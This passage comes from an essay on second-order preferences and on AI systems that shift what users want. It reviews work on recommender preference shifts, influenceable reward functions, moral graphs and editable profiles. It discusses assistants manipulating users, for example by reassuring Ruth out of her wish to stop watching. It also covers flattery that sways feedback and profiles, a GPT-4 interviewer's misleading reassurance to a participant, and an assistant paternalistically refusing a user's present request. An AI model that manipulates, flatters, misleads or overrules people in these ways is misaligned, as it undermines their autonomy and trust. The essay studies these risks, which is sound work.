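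Answers to these questions are still non-binding self-reports, and a person who wants to sound thoughtful may say that everything bothers her. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules suggest a check. At another point in the interview, the interviewer could ask Ruth about wishes she probably doesn't have, such as whether it bothers her that she doesn't love golf, or whether she wishes the videos appealed to her more. If she says yes to those too, the interviewer has learned that she tends to agree with whatever she is asked, and should be slow to change her feed.

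## When AI systems change what people want, 2022 to 2026

Even if an interviewer correctly records Ruth's wish not to crave videos, her evening assistant may change that wish. Suppose engineers reward the assistant when what Ruth wants matches what she wishes she wanted. The assistant can earn the reward either by helping her lose the craving or by talking her out of the wish. The second might take only a few kind remarks about everybody needing to unwind.

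### Tastes that are easier to serve

The same problem arises with ordinary tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a platform has more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore raise its score by moving people towards the tastes that are easiest to serve, even without being instructed to. A recommender that optimises only for the next click can also shift people's tastes as a side effect.

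They propose forecasting these shifts before releasing a recommender and penalising those that stray from a "safe" baseline. In their model, a person's tastes are a list of numbers, u, and each item has a matching list, x. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to her. If Ruth's tastes are 3 for comedy and 1 for news, a clip that scores 2 on comedy and 0 on news is worth 6 to her.

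Nobody can observe a person's tastes, u, directly, so the researchers train a neural network on records of what a platform offered people and what they picked. The network estimates a person's next tastes from her history, and an assumed rule converts those tastes into a probability for each item on offer. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the items people actually picked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it offer a list to a simulated person, draw a choice from the model, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

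They use two baselines. One is the person's starting tastes, u<sub>0</sub>. The other is the tastes she would develop if she saw items at random, which roughly stands in for having no recommender. The new recommender then tries to maximise a sum:

$$x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\,(x_t \cdot u_0) + \nu_2\,(x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the item the person picks at time t, u<sub>t</sub> represents her tastes at that time, and the two ν's are weights that the designer chooses. Suppose both weights are 1. A clip worth 8 by Ruth's current tastes but 1 by each baseline scores 10, while a clip worth 5 by all three scores 15. The recommender therefore gains less from serving a taste that it created in Ruth.

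The researchers tested the method on simulated people. These are the average totals for two recommenders that planned ahead, one trained on engagement alone and one trained with the penalty:

| Tastes used to value the recommendations | Engagement alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

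The penalised recommender got about 30% less engagement, but the items it served also suited users' original tastes. It did nearly as well when trained only on the network's forecasts, so the penalty works if designers can predict how tastes change. The simulation can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people, because the researchers deliberately designed it to reward manipulation.

The penalty for gradually weaning a user off videos would also be the same for Ruth and Maya, because both start with a taste for them. That protects Maya's taste, which she is content with, but also the craving Ruth would like to lose. The random baseline doesn't help, since what Ruth would want after a month of random clips has nothing to do with what she wishes she wanted.

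### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this objection to the penalty and to several similar remedies. Some people are glad of the changes that a recommender causes in them. Knowing what caused a change doesn't reveal whether the person welcomes it, so they conclude that a recommender has to learn people's meta-preferences. They classify attitudes in a two-by-two table:

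| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Ruth's videos are a guilty pleasure, while Maya's are a righteous one because she is content with her evenings. Someone who hates exercise and wishes she didn't has a guilty hatred. The table leaves out Frankfurt's wanton, who has never considered whether he likes his own tastes. Ashton and Franklin ask whether people with a guilty pleasure want different recommendations from people who simply like the same thing, and the later experiment with ideal preferences suggests that many do.

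People can dislike one of their tastes now without wanting to lose it later. Ashton and Franklin call preferences about one's future preferences "conative preferences". One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. But a man who is embarrassed by his love of gossip shows may want to keep it, if he watches them every week with his sister. A recommender that treated his embarrassment as a request for change would spoil those evenings. Recommenders can also fail people by reinforcing a taste they hope to outgrow.

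People also care how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin call these concerns "preference-change preferences", a term from their earlier work with Gorman and Armstrong. Most people welcome changes that come from learning or practice, but object when someone deliberately changes their preferences without permission, which is roughly how Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation. They don't require the influence to be secret, because a person can know exactly how a technique works and still fall for it. Ruth might be glad to lose her craving by keeping her phone in the kitchen for a month, but furious to lose it because her assistant had made her terrified of insomnia.

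This example also shows that second-order preferences alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Ruth wants to prefer sleep, and the assistant that frightens her gives her that preference, but she objects to the method. The assistant therefore needs information about which methods she accepts as well as which preferences she would like to have.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a person's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also show people the preferences it has inferred, with examples from their history. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, she can reply that she only watched them with her mother.

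Asking for consent to each clip would miss gradual changes, because the recommender could truthfully tell Ruth that each of a thousand clips was harmless and she could still end the year with a stronger craving. As in Bruckner's proposal, the default settings matter more than any single clip, so the recommender should ask her about those. It should ask at a calm time of day, because at eleven at night she might agree to any settings that gave her a video right away.

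Ashton and Franklin admit a larger problem, which is that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her consent. They don't know how easy that would be. Asking for consent, as they propose, gives real protection only if meta-preferences are hard to change.

### Are second-order preferences more stable?

Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, which can change from moment to moment. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what a woman wants for lunch, but it won't change her meta-preference for being healthy, although a chronic illness might change that. They cite a 2019 book by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew for the claim and report no measurements of their own.

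The example doesn't quite fit the claim, because wanting to be healthy is a first-order preference about one's body. Long-term goals like this presumably do outlast an appetite for chips. A fairer test would compare that appetite with her wish not to have it.

Much of the supporting evidence has the same weakness. Kanwal and Tran review research finding that people keep stable commitments to acting like the sort of person they believe they are, and that broad values such as security and benevolence persist across societies. They place preferences about which motives should govern action in the same layer as those commitments. If they are right, Ruth's wish may be fairly durable. But a person can hold a value for decades without forming any view about her own desires.

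Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment is a more direct comparison, since people changed the choices that broke their rules far more often than they dropped the rules. But it covered only one sitting and didn't involve cravings.

Other evidence suggests that second-order preferences may be changeable. According to Franklin and colleagues, people often settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how somebody presents the issue. This counts against stability because second-order preferences are meant to settle such conflicts. Kanwal and Tran also describe a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Wording can probably also affect how people answer questions about their second-order preferences, such as "Do you wish you didn't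 want this?"

"Stable" can also mean several things. Suppose Ruth rates her craving at 2 out of 10 every noon and 8 every midnight, and has for six years. She rates her wish to be rid of it at 6 all day, but she has had the wish only since March. The wish is steadier within a day, while the craving has lasted much longer. Neither fact shows which would be harder to change deliberately, and that kind of stability matters most when an assistant has something to gain.

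The reason for a change matters too. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes between changes that come from learning something about the world and changes in what a person fundamentally wants. If Ruth's doctor convinces her that she gets plenty of sleep and she stops minding the videos, her wish may have depended on a mistaken belief. A system shouldn't treat the change as a sign that her wishes are flimsy.

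To test Ashton and Franklin's claim properly, researchers would need to ask the same people how much they want something and how much they want to want it, repeating both questions at different times of day and over several months, and compare how much each answer changes. None of the findings above comes from such a comparison. Researchers could also give some participants an assistant that argues against what they want to want, and others one that argues against what they want.

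### What chatbots do to opinions

Researchers have run experiments of that second kind on political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

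Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Users of a real chatbot can avoid open conversations, so the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, mainly by supplying more information faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

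None of these studies measured second-order preferences, and how far they apply is debatable. Ruth has presumably thought more about her own evenings than most people have about an economic policy, so she may be harder to persuade. But an evening assistant deals with her videos every night, while an economic policy may rarely come up in conversation. She may also start the persuasive conversation herself by asking whether she should feel bad about watching. And she has a motive to believe a comforting answer, since it would let her enjoy the videos without guilt.

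### Which Ruth should do the scoring?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If engineers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

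To analyse such cases, they modify the standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. The reward function is usually fixed, but in their version it depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. The designer therefore has to decide which θ to use when scoring each action.

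An invented example about Ruth shows how much that decision matters. Her assistant plans ten evenings. One evening of reassurance is enough to remove her wish, while helping her towards sleep leaves it in place.

| What happens in an evening | Score from Ruth with her wish | Score from Ruth without it |
|---|---|---|
| Help towards sleep | 5 | 1 |
| Videos, without comment | 2 | 9 |
| Videos and reassurance | 0 | 9 |

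Adding up ten evenings gives a total for each plan:

| Plan | Ruth scores each evening at the time | Ruth as she starts scores everything | Ruth as she ends scores everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten evenings of help | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One evening of reassurance, then videos | 81 | 18 | 90 |
| Ten evenings of videos, without comment | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Scoring each evening at the time favours reassurance, because the assistant gets a low score for one evening and then 9 a night from a woman who no longer minds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-term engagement have roughly this objective. They also prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, a system with this objective will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward is higher after the change.

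Scoring everything by the preferences Ruth ends up with makes reassurance look even better, because the evening she would have hated now counts as 9. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles it, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected them.

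A system that always obeys a person's starting preferences can hold her to them after she has good reasons to change, even though this rule gives what looks like the right answer for Ruth, whose starting self picks help. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and a therapy chatbot that learns from him and keeps encouraging them. Their other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose great ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him until he succeeds, and continues even after he finds that he hates the life.

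Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives. One scores actions by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, and another forbids any influence on preferences. Under either one, the AI gives up the chance to help someone change for the better. Their most cautious proposal requires every possible version of the person to rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. In the example, Ruth without her wish would give ten evenings of help a total of 10, compared with 90 for videos without comment, so help fails. Reassurance also fails, because Ruth with her wish gives it 18, compared with 20 for videos without comment, and the assistant can only leave her to watch her videos.

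Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general answer, partly because the same numbers can describe very different cases. Ruth's numbers would also fit the lapsed Baptist who still feels guilty about beer. A friend who reassures him until his leftover wish for abstinence disappears is doing him a favour. He differs from Ruth in his third-order preference, since he would like to lose his wish and she would not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly. Ruth's objection to losing her wish appears only as the 0 she gives to an evening of reassurance. They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another, so that Ruth could object to the change itself. Someone would still have to choose which of her states of mind the score should come from.

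### Approval from the person at the end

Kanwal and Tran choose the later Ruth. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints, which they also call meta-preferences. One is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person not be too dissatisfied, looking back, with how things went:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

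Here τ is everything that happened over the period, including how her preferences changed, and θ<sub>T</sub> is her preferences at the end. D<sub>refl</sub> measures her dissatisfaction, which is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The designer sets ε<sub>refl</sub>, the amount of dissatisfaction to allow. The idea makes sense for many changes in preference. A woman who dreaded physiotherapy may be grateful for it a year later, and it would be strange to count only her dread.

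But a system can meet the constraint by changing the person who judges the outcome. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction. Suppose it is the highest total Ruth gives any of the three plans at the end, minus the total she gives the plan that was carried out. After ten evenings of help, she still has her wish and thinks help was the best plan, so the gap is 0. After reassurance, she has lost her wish and gives reassurance 90, her highest total, so the gap is again 0. After ten evenings of videos without comment, she still has her wish and gives help 50 and the videos 20, so the gap is 30.

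With an allowance of either 5 or 0, the constraint therefore permits the assistant to help Ruth or to talk her out of her wish, but not to leave her alone. If the assistant estimates her well-being from her nightly satisfaction, it will choose reassurance, because 81 is more than 50. Kanwal and Tran's idea of well-being also includes objective parts of a good life, so a good estimate might count the lost sleep against reassurance. The estimate would then protect Ruth without any help from the endorsement constraint.

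They mention that a designer could instead ask for endorsement over a period of time. This helps little if the change comes early. In the example, Ruth holds her wish on only the first of the ten evenings under the reassurance plan. That evening she would have rated the plan 32 points below help, but the gap averages 3.2 points over the ten evenings, which is still within the allowance.

Kanwal and Tran have two other constraints that could protect second-order wishes. One limits how far a person's expected preferences may move from a baseline, both at any moment and in total. If Ruth's wish has a strength of 6 and the limit at any moment is 2, the assistant can't talk her below 4. But if she wants her craving to fall from 8 to 2, the same limit blocks most of that change. Ashton and Franklin raised the same objection to the 2022 penalty. A designer could set a tighter limit for wishes than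 for cravings, which would suit Ruth but leave the lapsed Baptist stuck with his guilt. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline without intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction.

The other constraint forbids a system from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs influence her preferences. This would stop the assistant from telling Ruth that nobody needs more than five hours of sleep, but not from truthfully telling her every night how many other people watch videos in bed.

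Requiring Ruth's approval both at the start and at the end would work in her case. Help has a gap of 0 by both her starting and ending standards, while reassurance has a gap of 32 by her starting standard. But this requirement gives the earlier person a permanent veto, and the Baptist would have used that veto at sixteen. Armstrong's short hypothetical questions don't solve this either, because they limit the interview's influence but not that of an assistant that has been talking to Ruth for months.

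The preferences about preference change that Ashton and Franklin describe suggest a better rule. At the start, Ruth could say which ways of changing her mind she would accept. She might trust a change that followed a month of good sleep or a long talk with her sister, but not one that followed nightly reassurance from a product that earns more when she watches. Her later approval would then count only if she reached it in a way she had accepted. The rule would allow the Baptist to lose his guilt if, at sixteen, he had been willing to let his own reasoning change him, even though he would have hated the result.

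The assistant could try to change these preferences too, so Ruth should state them before it has had much influence on her, and it should have no part in revising them. Someone also has to find out what changed her mind. The forecasting method from 2022 might help, because it estimates how a person's preferences would have developed under a different system. But Carroll and colleagues have so far tested it only on simulated people, whose preferences they already knew.

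## Asking people which values they endorse with language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model can ask Ruth every month what she thinks of her videos and what has changed her mind, whereas a free app could not afford a human interviewer for each user. It can also describe a pattern in her record in a sentence, such as "You like short videos late at night", and ask whether she approves of it. Earlier systems stored the same pattern as a number that she could neither read nor dispute. Researchers have built systems that conduct such interviews and write such descriptions, but they have mostly asked people whether the descriptions are accurate and seldom whether they want them to be true.

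### From a slogan to a value card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The participant then told GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

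People often began with a slogan or a rule, and the interviewing model responded by asking about their own choices. It might ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had last lived by it or whom they admire for doing so, and what they or that person paid attention to at the time. The questions were meant to find criteria that matter to someone for their own sake. A woman choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but she may cherish one that is quiet enough for a real talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value. The model wrote these criteria up as a "value card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. The researchers report that 97% of participants got as far as a card.

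They also published one interview in full. The participant first said that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Under questioning, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion herself. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She approved of it for Christians but objected to it for anybody else, because encouraging a Muslim in his faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide its conversations with all users. She then accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

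The reassurance was misleading because the study pooled the cards into a target for a model that would talk to everybody, and the card she had seen did not say it applied only to Christians. Counting her as endorsing it would record her consent to something she had refused. A record of approval is useful only if it includes what the person approved and for whom.

### Which value is wiser?

The cards alone don't show which value an assistant should follow when two conflict, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values were wiser. They counted value A as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A makes clear what was important about B, or because A balances B against something else that matters.

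It is hard to ask a stranger which of two values is wiser, so GPT-4 turned the question into stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In one story, someone who wants to instil discipline realises that the purpose of discipline was achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more effective way to reach them. If a majority agreed that this person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from discipline to curiosity and labelled it with the context. The "moral graph" is the collection of all these arrows.

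To find the best value in each context, they used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. A value scores well if it improves on values that themselves score well. Suppose people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and judge a third value, doing projects together, wiser than curiosity. If we count direct wins, curiosity and projects tie at one each. In the usual version of PageRank, each value passes on 85% of its score, so the scores are in these proportions:

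$$1 \;:\; 1 + 0.85 \;:\; 1 + 0.85 \times 1.85 \;=\; 1 : 1.85 : 2.57$$

Projects rank first because the vote for curiosity over discipline also counts indirectly for any value that improves on curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

They hoped that the method would rank experienced people's values highest without anyone having to choose the experts. As evidence, they tracked "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in the order by direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it concerns one value in one scenario, and only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations, about 13, produced that value.

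The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and participants took a median of 15 minutes. Approval was high for a study that covered abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value placed between two others, one judged wiser by other participants and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the placement was fair.

The stories are the study's weak point. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so some participants may simply have been agreeing with a well-told story. A story could just as easily describe a girl who drops every instrument after a month until a strict teacher gets her through the dull part of learning the violin. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could sway people and that nobody yet knows by how much. Giving half the participants the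 reverse of each story would be a simple way to measure this.

### How a moral graph differs from a meta-ranking

Sen's meta-ranking, a ranking of whole preference orderings, also compares ways of choosing instead of things to choose. The two are otherwise quite different:

| | Meta-ranking | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | Whole preference orderings | Values, two at a time, within a context |
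| Who compares them | One person | Many people, by majority |
| Standard | Morality, or another that the person adopts | Wisdom |
| Intended use | Judging or guiding a person's preferences | Guiding a model that talks to everyone |
| Cycles | Impossible, because it is a ranking | Possible |

Cycles can appear in a moral graph even if every participant is consistent. Suppose three people rank curiosity, discipline and warmth in a parent from wisest to least wise. The first ranks them curiosity, discipline, warmth; the second, discipline, warmth, curiosity; and the third, warmth, curiosity, discipline. By two votes to one, curiosity beats discipline, discipline beats warmth, and warmth beats curiosity.

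Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, and left its arrows out when they combined the votes. They regard such cycles as signs of a conflict that no wiser value can resolve, and suggest separate models for the two sides, or an ordinary vote. But finding only one cycle is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the graph has just 100 arrows for the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values. Most of the cycles that people's opinions might have produced could not have appeared.

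A bigger difference for Ruth is that the moral graph doesn't record what anybody wants for herself. Suppose participants agree that, for people who are up late, "protecting tomorrow's energy" is wiser than "unwinding without guilt". Ruth and Maya might both vote for that ranking after reading a story about a tired nurse. An assistant that followed it would urge both of them to go to bed, and Maya would lose evenings she is content with because of her opinion about a fictional nurse. A narrower context, such as "when the user has said she wants to stop", would protect Maya. But somebody would then have to ask her whether she wants to stop, because the graph doesn't contain her answer.

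### Preferences as evidence of reasons

The interview collects values because its designers think preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. A preference shows that someone ranked one option above another, but not why. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, which the paper models in three steps: they evaluate the options by several standards, weigh the results against one another as far as they can, and then decide. At eleven at night, Ruth might rate the videos highly for fun and sleep highly for how she will feel at work. If she weighs these differently by noon, her preference shifts too, although her standards are the same.

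On this view, a person's choices are data about her values, and an assistant should try to learn those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already treat comparisons this way without saying so. An annotator who picks the more helpful of two chatbot answers is usually applying a standard of helpfulness rather than reporting what she would like for herself, so her pick is evidence of what that standard requires.

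Knowing the reasons also helps with new cases. An assistant can use the fact that Ruth wants to laugh after a bad shift to look for a funny audiobook. Her choice of videos over sleep wouldn't be enough to tell whether she would like one. The paper also suggests giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought, so Ruth's purchase of a lockable box on a Sunday afternoon could count for more than a tap at midnight.

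Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too. Ruth might wish she preferred sleep because she is more patient with people when rested. If an assistant already has the information that she values patience, the wish may seem to add nothing.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, from December 2025, criticises second-order preferences by name. Edelman and colleagues object that they depend on judgements from outside the preference framework, and that such repairs can remove obviously distorted preferences but do little else. They also argue that eliciting preferences of any kind requires some theory of what values are, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite and an interviewer has to choose which to ask about. For example, to find out whether a man values integrity, she must already know that it is useful to ask about promises under pressure.

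A defender of second-order preferences can answer the complaint about exclusion fairly easily. Ruth's wish rules out her craving but also includes what she would like to want instead, and a meta-ranking can order all the alternatives. The point about choosing questions is correct, but it applies equally to an interview about values. The GPT-4 interviewer also followed a theory, based largely on the philosopher Charles Taylor.

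The defender's best reply is that the interview depends on endorsement. To separate a value from a habit or a social pressure, the interviewer asks whether attending to something is part of living well for this person, and whether the finished card captures what she cares about. If she says yes, she is approving of one of her own ways of choosing, which is very close to a second-order preference. Edelman and colleagues rely on the same idea when they want systems to recognise changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection.

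But the defender has to concede that a wish without a reason is hard to apply. Whether Ruth's wish covers endless bedtime stories, for example, depends on why she has it. A list of values can't replace the wish either, because it might never reveal that a man is embarrassed by his love of gossip shows. So an interviewer should record both the wish and the reason for it.

### Profiles that people can edit

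*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for describing in plain language what a system has inferred from a person's choices. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It condenses these reasons into about ten themes, which for films include emotional depth, humour and suspense, and judges how the options compare on each theme. The system then estimates from a person's choices how much weight she gives each theme.

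They tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 people on films. Everyone made 20 choices. After each one, two of the three groups saw three inferences such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could affirm or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-point scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system chose the weights θ that minimised this sum:

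$$-\log P(\text{choices};\,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

The first term is smallest when θ makes the person's choices likely, and the second discourages large weights. In the third, θ̄ stands for the weights that her edits imply, and μ for how far the system trusts them. The researchers then compared the result with a model that used the same themes and choices but ignored the edits:

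| Task and type of edit | Change in accuracy on held-out choices (percentage points) | Preference for the profile that used the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-point scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five-point scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The last column shows how people compared the two profiles on a six-point scale, with positive numbers favouring the profile that used the edits. People preferred that profile in every group. But among those who affirmed or removed inferences about films, it predicted their choices no better than the other profile did, as the drop of 0.7 points is well within what chance could produce.

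People may like a description because they helped to write it, or because it flatters their taste. Some may also have edited it towards the taste they would like to have. That would make the profile worse at predicting their choices but better as a record of what they endorse, though the experiment can't separate this from a wish to be flattered. Participants also rated how accurate the predictions were, and Wojtowicz and colleagues say people "endorse" a prediction when they rate it as more accurate. Ruth and Maya could both honestly affirm "You love short videos." The same screen could easily include a second question, "Would you like to keep this preference?"

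Adding that question wouldn't be enough, because of how the formula uses edits. Suppose there is only one weight, for videos over sleep, and λ is zero. Ruth's choices imply a weight of 1.39, and she edits it to −1.39 because that is what she wishes she wanted. With μ = 1, after 20 evenings of her usual behaviour, the system would still predict that she picks videos 69% of the time. This would rise to 77% after 100 evenings and 80% after 1,000, as if she had never made the edit. In the experiment, too, edits helped most when the system had data on few choices. Relying less on the edit as choices accumulate is sensible if the edit is a clue to what she will do next, but another 900 evenings of videos don't make her wish weaker evidence of what she wants to want.

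### Helping people who don't know yet

Some users don't know what to put in a profile until they learn more. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, divide the features of a product into those people can judge at once, such as price, those they can judge only after seeing examples, and those they need explained. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and each person needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases, and explanations in 75%.

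Ruth might not know whether she wants to lose her craving until she has spent a week sleeping properly, so an assistant could suggest that she try this before asking her.

The researchers didn't examine whether people endorsed their new preferences, or whether different examples would have produced different ones. They also built a test in which language models advise simulated shoppers. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. When it had to help the shopper develop her preferences in conversation, the two reached the right item only 27.6% of the time. But each simulated shopper has a fixed target item, and all her preferences match it, so the model can help her discover what she wants but can't change it. The test therefore can't measure the danger that matters most for Ruth, which is that a model could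 talk her into wanting something else.

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask better questions about people's preferences. The researchers take a profile of someone's taste in films, delete it piece by piece, and teach the model to ask the question that would restore each piece. A simulated user answers from the full profile, and the model's score depends on how much of the profile its questions recover. A language model wrote these profiles from people's film ratings. If a profile contains nothing about what someone wishes she liked, the training won't teach the model to ask about it. The method would probably work for second-order preferences, but someone would first have to interview enough real people to write profiles that include them.

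### Three routes into training

A designer who had asked Ruth and Maya what they endorse could use their answers to train a model in at least three ways. None of the experiments above used any of these, so the figures below are illustrative.

The assistant could ask Ruth at breakfast whether it should learn from what she chose the night before, and discard the choices she disowns. If she disowns 60 of her 80 video evenings, 20 evenings of videos and 20 of sleep remain, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to zero. Maya disowns none, so her gap stays at 1.39. But if Ruth disowns all 80, only sleep remains, and the fitted model will overstate her wish by implying that she never wants a video, even on a Friday.

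Leading questions are the most likely failure here. If the assistant asks "Do you stand by that?" only after late nights, Maya may infer that she shouldn't and start disowning evenings she enjoyed. Asking about a random selection of evenings, including early ones, would make the question less leading. It would still need careful wording, because chatbots can change people's opinions in a single conversation.

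**Reweighting comparisons.** The designer could instead keep every evening and count the disowned ones for less. Armstrong's method lowers the weight of a preference, whereas this one lowers the weight of the choices used to infer it. If each of Ruth's 80 video evenings has weight w, the gap is:

$$\ln\frac{80w}{20} = \ln(4w)$$

At w = 0.5 the model predicts that she will pick videos 67% of the time, and at w = 0.25 she is equally likely to pick either option. This is less drastic than filtering, but someone has to express her disapproval as a number.

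The main risk here is that people answer to suit their self-image. Suppose the assistant asks Maya to rate her approval of her late evenings out of ten. She is quite content with them but a little ashamed to admit it, so she answers three. If the designer sets w to 0.3, the model's prediction for videos drops from 80% to 55%, and the assistant starts recommending that she go to bed, even though she doesn't want to change.

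Both routes also give wrong results if the two women share one reward model. With w = 0.25 for Ruth and 1 for Maya, their pooled record amounts to 100 evenings of videos and 40 of sleep. The model therefore favours videos 71% of the time for both, which is too high for Ruth and too low for Maya.

**Conditioning on an approved profile.** A shared model can treat Ruth and Maya differently if it receives a description of the user with each request. Ruth's profile might read, "I enjoy short videos but would like to want them less. Help me stop at eleven on work nights." Maya's might read, "I enjoy short videos and I'm happy with that." But a model trained only to predict choices would still treat them alike, so the training labels have to change as well. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar for the moral graph, with annotators or a language model rating each answer by how well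 it follows the winning value for its context. The raters could instead judge how well an answer serves a person with the given profile.

This is the most promising of the three routes because each woman can read what the system will use and correct it. But flattery can easily distort the profile. A model that has learned to please people might offer Maya "You value deep rest and intentional evenings", and she might accept it because it sounds like someone she would admire. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from what a model suggested and they did not object to. The assistant could reduce this risk by letting Maya write the first draft and showing her what it would do differently on an ordinary Tuesday before she approves anything.

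A profile can also make an assistant paternalistic. Ruth comes home late at night after a day at the hospital with her father and asks for one silly clip. If the assistant refuses because of a sentence she approved in March, it is overruling her current request with her earlier one. She could prevent this by having the profile control only default settings such as autoplay.
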